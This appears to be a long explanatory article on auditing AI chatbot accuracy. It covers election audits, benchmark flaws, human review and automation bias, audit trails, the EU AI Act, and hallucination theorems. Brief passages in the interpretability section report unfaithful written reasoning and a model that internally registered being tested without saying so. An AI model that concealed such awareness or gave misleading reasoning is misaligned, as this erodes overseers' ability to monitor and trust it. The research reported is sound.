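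Testers may also access a model differently from voters. The ISD team tested five of the six models through the programmers' interface, or API, which may lack the public app's instructions and safeguards. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in 2024 a Meta spokesperson called an API-based audit "meaningless" because voters would not use the tested model directly. But Proof News expected voters to encounter such models through apps that other companies had built on them. An API test is relevant to those apps, but it is weaker evidence about the chatbot on Meta's or OpenAI's own site.

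An error rate also depends on whether unanswered questions are counted. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If 32 of 100 questions get no answer and 10 get a wrong one, the error rate is 10% of questions but about 15% of answers, and only 58 of the 100 voters get a correct answer.

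An audit in English alone would have missed other problems that Spanish speakers faced. In the ISD audit, the share of accurate and complete answers to ordinary questions was 71% in English but 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left things out. Greene also found lower accuracy in Spanish.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Answer keys contain mistakes too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions contain errors, such as a wrong key or more than one right answer. These errors inflate the apparent error rate proportionally more for better systems. If a model that is actually right 99% of the time loses the mark on all of those questions, it scores about 93%, so its apparent error rate is 7% instead of 1%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the apparent error rate rises from 10% to 16%.

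A correct answer key can also become outdated. Early in 2026, Arizona moved that year's primary election from 4 August to 21 July, so a key written in December 2025 would have marked the new date as wrong. Anyone who reuses a test has to recheck the key as well as the model.

Programs that grade answers need the same maintenance. Terminal-Bench 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks from version 4.0 but updates the programs that check whether an agent has completed them. The same work can therefore pass in one version and fail in the other.

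Another problem is contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training. It may then repeat remembered answers and do worse on new questions of the same kind. Testers can look for this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores. Across 86 models, the average net score on AA-Omniscience was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, whereas widespread contamination would have made it higher.

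An average over 86 models could still hide one or two that had trained on the public questions. Private questions aren't perfectly safe either, because testers have to send them to a company's servers to test a closed model. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, avoids some of this risk by continually collecting new problems from competitions, but a new set may be harder or easier than the last.

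### Changes after the test

A measured accuracy rate can go out of date within days. Google's AI summaries of election questions averaged 224.5 words in late January 2026. From about 2 February, many responses had only nine words above a list of links, though full summaries returned on some later dates. This change happened while States United was collecting its data, so its results for Google combine what were effectively two products.

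Sometimes a model's score changes only because the test has changed. When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. Someone comparing a September score with an October one could have mistaken the drop for a decline in the models.

People's questions change too. Most users who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). But for judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote. A test of registration deadlines doesn't measure the quality of that help. Answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on a project studying chatbots' election answers. The project's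 researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy.

For these reasons, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring. A hospital could do the same on a small scale by rerunning 200 fixed questions every month to detect changes in the chatbot, and adding 50 new ones from its logs to keep up with what staff are asking.

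## Organising human review and keeping an audit trail

A hospital can use a measured error rate to estimate how many of its chatbot's answers will be wrong next month, but not which ones. Its staff can't read every answer closely, so the hospital has to decide which ones to check. It also has to keep records so that others can investigate the errors reviewers miss.

### Deciding what people check

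1. *Run the automatic checks on everything.* Software can look up citations and redo calculations at almost no cost.
2. *Rank the answers by harm.* A child's drug dose belongs at the top and the cafeteria's opening hours at the bottom.
3. *Review every answer in the riskiest group* before anyone acts on it.
4. *Among the rest, check the quick ones first and sample the others at random.* If the sample contains more errors than expected, move that kind of answer up a group.
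5. *Record each result as verified, rejected or unresolved.*

"Unresolved" is for answers that the available evidence can't settle. A reviewer who finds Feynman's birthplace listed as Queens in the Caltech guide and as Manhattan in the Jewish Journal has neither verified nor refuted the answer. If the form offers only "right" and "wrong", the reviewer has to guess, and the guess will look like a finding. An unresolved answer should go to someone with better sources, or reach the user with a warning.

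Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when a check saves more time than it takes. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and finding an error takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it takes R minutes, while an error that slips through costs c minutes later. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q / κ and then saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays if

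q > κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If a missed error wastes only 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 10%. If showing the relevant passage next to the answer cuts the search to one minute, the threshold for the 600-minute error falls to 0.17%, so more answers are worth checking.

A company that wants to stop checking drafts needs evidence that its error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that a threshold of 0.85% requires 352 checked drafts without an error. The formula is of little use when a missed error could injure a patient, because nobody can sensibly express that harm in minutes.

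### What one reviewer achieves

Suppose 2% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a reviewer who reads them all catches 80% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct answers.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good answers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The error rate among the answers that reach users falls from 2% to about 0.4%. But three-quarters of the 65 flags are false alarms, so if the reviewer deletes every flagged answer, 49 people lose a good answer. A colleague who rechecks the flagged answers can restore most of the good ones but won't find the 4 errors among the other 935.

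If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, a second person reading those 935 answers would leave about one error undetected. But people, like models, tend to miss the same difficult errors.

The 80% catch rate is also an assumption. An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by adding answers with known errors to the review queue and removing them before release. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%.

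### How well people catch errors

How a tool presents its evidence can change what reviewers notice. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers about three articles on threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. They randomly assigned each participant to see the full article, three passages that software had picked from it, or a language model's explanation of the answer.

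| Help given | Time per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 81% to 86% in all three groups, with no significant difference, so you can't tell from that figure alone how many errors people missed because of the explanations.

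The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, although the model sometimes contradicted a wrong answer instead. An explanation that gives the case for and against an answer might do less harm. Short passages also have a weakness. Participants with the full text were the most accurate on answers that drew on several parts of an article, though their lead over those with passages was not statistically significant.

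Some errors are also much harder to spot than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures from company reports. The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as ones with confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell of a table, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. If all 20 errors in the worked example were of this last type, a reviewer with the same catch rate would miss about 14 of them instead of 4.

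Participants flagged fewer figures when they also had to type in the right value. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. Where a missed error is worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to let reviewers reject an answer with one click and leave the correction for later. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors.

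Errors were common in these experiments, but a reviewer who encounters one error in every 50 answers may become less attentive than one who encounters one in every three.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two results of this bias: people follow wrong advice, or they overlook problems that the system didn't flag.

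Training doesn't remove automation bias. In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT.

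*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) can separate improved accuracy from false reliance because its 46 physicians answered each dermatology question alone before seeing a model's answer and its sources. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

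Physicians made harmful changes much more often when they thought a citation supported the model. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused the changes. But it is consistent with the danger, described earlier, of checking only whether a source supports an answer.

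Estimates of the size of the bias vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right or the expert had already been wrong. Time pressure made the experts' errors larger but not more frequent.

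The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect in an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

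Automation bias may affect real work less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker evidence of it, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, software could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

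Warnings can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both warnings together, the trial can't separate their effects.

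Asking people to decide before they see the model's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It doesn't eliminate it, since the dermatology physicians had decided first too.

### The time that checking takes

Longer documents take far more than 45 seconds to check. *GDPval* (2025) measured this on 220 work tasks from many occupations. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times as fast as the expert, but graders preferred its work to the expert's in only 39% of comparisons. If the expert reviews every version and redoes the other 61%, the gain is

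404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

where 4.5 is the model's own time in minutes. The expert saves about a tenth of the time, not nearly all of it. Newer models need less redoing, but even if every version were acceptable, review would limit the gain to about 3.6 times.

A reviewer can save time by checking less, but the errors missed surface later. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. The share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%.

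### A conference with twice as many papers

In theoretical computer science, AI has sped up writing but not reviewing. The organisers of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them.

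They adopted these rules as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose it.

STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that every author must be human and that people remain responsible for all reviews and decisions.

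In early November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number despite the limit. The programme committee has 99 members. If the committee wrote three reviews per paper, each member would write about 50, up from about 24. Outside reviewers reduce this load, but they come from the same small field. The list predates the 16 November video deadline, and papers without a video count as withdrawn, so the final number may be lower.

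The video tests whether an author understands the result, not whether the proof is correct. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This lets them reject some papers without reading a long proof, but they may also reject a correct and important result because its author explains it badly.

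STOC's rules ration reviewers' attention instead of expanding it. ICLR, a machine learning conference, has done the same by limiting authors to 20 papers each, or one if they are new to the field's major conferences. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether its rules improve the selection. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is surveying its community about changes to its review process (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*).

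### What an audit trail must hold

Reviewers will miss some errors, and an audit trail lets an outsider reconstruct how an answer came about. If a nurse acted on a wrong dose from a hospital chatbot, an investigator would need the exact answer the nurse saw and the following items.

| Item | What it lets an auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Model and dated version | Which system gave the answer, and whether other answers from it need checking |
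| Full input, including hidden instructions and earlier messages | Whether the nurse left out the patient's weight, or the hospital's instructions caused the error |
| Copies of the retrieved documents | Whether the guideline was wrong, or the model misread it |
| Settings, such as temperature and seed | How much chance entered the answer, and how to set up a fair rerun |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether a calculator or database returned the wrong value |
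| Time of each step | Which guideline was in force, and whether the review came before or after the nurse acted |
| Reviewer, verdict and evidence | Who approved the answer, on what grounds, and what they changed |

Audit trails often save links to documents instead of copies, which is a weakness because a page may change before anyone investigates. Saved material matters even more once the provider has retired the model, because nobody can rerun the request.

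Some researchers already keep most of these items. The records behind *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares experts working with and without AI, include the provider, model version, interface, source files, outside tools and full transcripts. They also show how long the expert worked and waited at each turn.

An ordinary review time doesn't show that the review was good. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. A very short time can show that a review was inadequate, since somebody who approved 200 long answers in ten minutes can't have read them.

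An audit trail is weak evidence if staff can edit it after an accident, so the software should add corrections as new entries and keep the old ones. Full inputs may contain patients' details, so the hospital has to restrict who can read them. But the people affected need a way to obtain the relevant entries, which the sub-postmasters did not have with Horizon's error logs.

### Program traces and stated reasoning

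A program trace records each step of a run and the values at that point. For the first version of the leap-year function, it would show that the program divided 1900 by 4, found no remainder and returned "yes". A programmer can see from this that the function never tested whether the year was divisible by 100.

A developer could record every number a language model calculates while answering, but no step in that record would have a label such as "birthplace taken from Wikipedia". The audit trail shows the model's input and output, but usually not why one led to the other.

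Many models write out their reasoning before an answer, but they generate this text like any other, and nothing guarantees that it is an accurate trace of the calculation behind the answer. The text may omit something that influenced the answer, or the model may reach an answer early and then generate plausible grounds for it. The reasoning can even contradict the answer, as it did in the fact-checking model's verdict on Labor Day.

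An auditor can test the model's stated reasons by changing the input. Suppose the auditor adds "my teacher thinks it was Manhattan" to the question about Feynman, and the model's answer usually changes from Queens to Manhattan. If the written reasoning mentions only biographies, it has left out something that affected the answer. The reasoning is still worth saving, because it may contain a claim or calculation that someone can check.

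If a developer has published a model's training data, software can search it for passages that match an answer word for word, as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace does for the institute's own models. A page containing "Feynman was born in Queens" shows where the model could have learned the phrase. It doesn't show that the claim is true or that this page caused the answer, since thousands of others may repeat the claim. The lack of a match doesn't prove that the model made the claim up, because models paraphrase. Outsiders can't run this search for most commercial models because their training data isn't public.

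### Where interpretability stands

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. If it fully succeeded, an auditor could read a model's calculation much as a programmer reads a trace, but that goal is still distant. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

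One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic has had more success in translating a model's internal numbers into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a set of hidden-state numbers in words, and the other reconstructs the numbers from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the same information. The method revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 represented internally that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

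The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true explanations, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. An auditor should likewise treat such a description as a lead to confirm. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems built on tools of this kind, but Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Even an imperfect monitor can help people decide what to review. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers human review when it detects a mistake or an unauthorised action. The institute also warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could get worse as AI develops.

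### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or grade exams. A chatbot that only answers general questions is not normally considered high-risk.

- *Logging.* Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
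- *Retention.* Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.
- *Oversight.* Under Article 14, the design must let people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

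These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Organisations should check these dates against the current text of the Act.

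Article 12 specifies in detail what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For other systems, a log could satisfy the article without containing everything an investigator would want. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short, since people can take years to discover that a decision about them was wrong. The Act also does not set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch.

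Medicine has older and more specific rules. In the United States, Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations covers electronic records that the agency's other rules require, for example in clinical trials and drug manufacturing. Companies must keep a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of every entry, change and deletion. A change may not hide the earlier value, and companies must keep the trail for as long as the record. They must also validate their systems for accuracy and consistent performance.

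If an employee of a drug manufacturer asks a chatbot to draft a production report and pastes the text into the company's records, the audit trail will show who entered the text, when, and what anyone changed afterwards. But an inspector can't find out how the model produced the draft unless the company also saves the request, the model version and the documents the model used.

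## Which answers no check can settle

A reviewer who marks an answer "unresolved" can often settle it later with a better source, but some answers can never be settled. Researchers have also proved theorems about errors that models can't avoid or detectors can't find, though most of these theorems cover less than the papers' titles suggest.

### Four things a checker may lack

Some claims are either true or false, but readers cannot get the evidence to check them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a sentence about what a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a stranger has no way to verify. An encyclopedia is more reliable here only because its rules exclude such claims, and a database only because it can leave the field empty, whereas a language model can generate a plausible answer about anyone's lunch.

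Other questions have no agreed standard for a right answer. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job to study music, a checker can verify the tuition fees in the reply but not the advice. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025) adds two difficulties. A sentence's truth may depend on facts about the patient that the model doesn't have, and even a true sentence may be the wrong thing to tell that patient. An encyclopedia can report who holds which view, and readers can check that report. A program can rank music schools by their graduates' salaries, and a tester can confirm the ranking, but somebody had to decide that salaries matter most.

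Nobody can check a forecast before the event. Even afterwards, neither rain nor dry weather proves a single forecast of a 30% chance of rain wrong. A checker has to collect many such forecasts and see whether it rained on about 30% of those days. A forecaster whose forecasts match outcomes in this way is *calibrated*. Encyclopedia editors can wait for the event before writing about it. Developers can test a weather program on past data, but the same test may not show how well a language model forecasts, because the model may have learned in training how those days turned out.

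A check can also take more work than redoing the task. To confirm that a summary of a 300-page report leaves out nothing important, a reviewer has to read the report, and could then write the summary themselves. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the more extreme example of listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40, the list has about 1.1 trillion entries. A program's list is far easier to verify, because someone can prove a few lines of code correct without reading the output. For an encyclopedia, a laborious check is sometimes worthwhile because thousands of readers benefit from it.

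### Every model is wrong about something

Xu and colleagues also prove that every language model gives wrong answers in some possible world. They describe each world by a "ground truth", a computable rule that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. They count any program that always stops with an output as a model, and say it hallucinates if even one output differs from the ground truth.

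The proof uses diagonalization, a method from set theory. Number the models and the questions, and write each model's answers in a row:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so Model 0 is wrong on question 0, Model 1 on question 1, and so on down the list. More training doesn't help, because the list includes every model at every stage of its training. If answers can be any text, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answer of every model up to that point in the list. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

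The ground truth in this proof is constructed solely to make the listed models fail. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate too, but the proof gives no error rate and doesn't identify any question about Feynman or drug doses that a model must get wrong. The proof also applies to any other kind of program, so it gives no reason to trust a spreadsheet more than a chatbot. Like Rice's theorem, it rules out perfection across all tasks but not on a particular one, such as the leap-year function.

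Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but object to the practical conclusions people draw from it. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still give users wrong answers extremely rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the 20th would give a wrong answer only about once in a million requests.

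Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, whatever the ground truth, training can make the error rate as low as anyone likes, given enough correct examples drawn from the same range of questions that users will ask. The method in their proof memorises questions and answers, which takes an impossible amount of data because there are more than 10^41 strings of letters and spaces as long as "Tell me about Richard Feynman". They use this method only to argue that if a model often makes mistakes, the cause is its data or its algorithms, not diagonalization.

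*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) replies that training data may not represent the situations in which people use a model. This is a good reason to doubt that errors will become negligible in practice, but it doesn't make the diagonal argument any more informative about error rates.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that are given examples from an unknown language and have to generate new ones. For some collections of possible languages, an algorithm can't stop making errors altogether, but the share of errors can shrink to zero. For others, no algorithm can keep the error rate below any fixed level short of 100%. These collections are mathematical constructions, so the result doesn't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong.

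### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a rate for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn grammar from examples, but knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to cover users' questions and the answer "I don't know".

The theorem is about base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. It depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose subject appears exactly once. If the training data contain 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%.

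1. Remove one of the 100 million statements at random. There is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, so the remaining data don't contain the date.
2. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody who isn't in the data. This way of estimating what a sample has missed comes from Alan Turing.
3. If users ask about people as often as the source mentions them, about 20% of their questions concern somebody unknown to the model.
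4. For these people the model can only guess, and it is wrong 364 times in 365, ignoring leap years.
5. The overall error rate is about 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9%.

The exact theorem guarantees slightly less. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.0%.

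Some facts, such as the capitals of countries, appear many times in training data, so the theorem doesn't require errors on them. Kalai and Vempala expected most published articles to appear several times too. If they are right, the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references, and the cause may instead be the limited amount of information that a model's parameters can hold.

### How declining to answer escapes the bound

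Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" whenever it hasn't seen a person's birthday. It makes no errors, but it is no longer calibrated, because the source always gives a date for these people and the model never does. In this example δ rises from 0 to 0.2, which pushes the lower limit below zero, so the theorem no longer implies that the model must make errors. However, a fifth of the questions get no answer.

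Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, does arithmetic with a calculator, and declines everything else. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, even this system's calculator is wrong in some possible world, but only one where, say, 3 + 8 isn't 11.

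Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model making statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone won't prevent this if the model keeps making such statements.

Their assumptions are strong, however. A "fact" is anything the source of the training data can contain, so a model trained only on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it correctly gave a birthplace that Wikipedia lacks. The proof also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can be right about sums it has never seen.

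*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses classical results in logic to show that a program that always stops and is never wrong must decline some questions that have a proof or a disproof, even with unlimited computing power. Mathematicians can prove some statements about whole numbers from a standard set of axioms and disprove others, but some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. Suppose a program always stops, answers "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, and may decline the rest. Its "yes" answers would separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, but logicians proved decades ago that no program can do this.

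This limit also applies to ordinary programs, but it disappears for simpler subjects. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can in principle answer every question correctly, although Xu and colleagues list this among the tasks that can take far too long to compute.

### Finding errors from true statements alone

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether software can determine if a model ever hallucinates. Their detector has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but isn't given which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and eventually receives all of them. It can also test whether the model would produce a given statement. The detector succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes right and stays right.

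Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is exactly as hard as identifying the real world from true statements, which is impossible for most collections of worlds. One of their examples is mistaken, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. They claim that no detector can succeed when the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. But that number is the smallest of its own multiples and will eventually appear, so a detector can identify the world by guessing the smallest number seen so far.

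A different example does work. All statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are true, or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model being tested produces every statement, true or false.

1. Show the detector statements 1, 2, 3 and so on until its verdict is "no hallucinations". It must reach this verdict at some point, because all the statements may be true.
2. Keep repeating the last statement. If no new one ever came, the later statements would be false, so the detector must eventually switch to "hallucinates".
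3. Continue with new statements until it switches back, then return to step 2.

If this goes on forever, the detector sees every statement. They are all true and the model never hallucinates, but the verdict never settles.

The difficulty disappears if experts mark statements as true or false, because the detector then only has to check whether the model would produce any of the false ones. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear among them.

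This supports the use of human feedback, in which people mark a model's bad answers as well as its good ones. More true text can't replace those marks, because it doesn't show which other statements are false. But the theorem doesn't prove that ordinary feedback is enough, since it assumes that every label is correct and that experts eventually label every possible statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. People's judgments can be poor labels. In experiments Imamura cites, many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance.

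The impossibility result is also narrow, because it concerns only whether a model ever makes an error on any of infinitely many statements. People can still check one birthplace against a birth certificate or estimate an error rate from 400 answers.

### Being wrong and knowing it

A system that can't always be right may still detect when it is likely to be wrong. In the birthday example, the base model gives every date for an unknown person a probability of about 1 in 365, and software could withhold the answer when the probabilities are this low. But the model may give a high probability to a mistake that most of the training texts share, and only outside evidence will reveal the error.

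In practice, models also answer when they should decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. In one test, the instructions gave enough credit for declining that a model should answer only if it was more than 75% sure. This is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −3 for a wrong answer. With those scores, an answer that has probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. All four models scored below zero on this scale, so each would have done better by declining every question.

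The researchers also had each model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who wants to rank first on accuracy has a reason not to use it. When the instructions stated the reward for declining, the same method improved every model's score. Like semantic entropy, the method misses errors that the model repeats.
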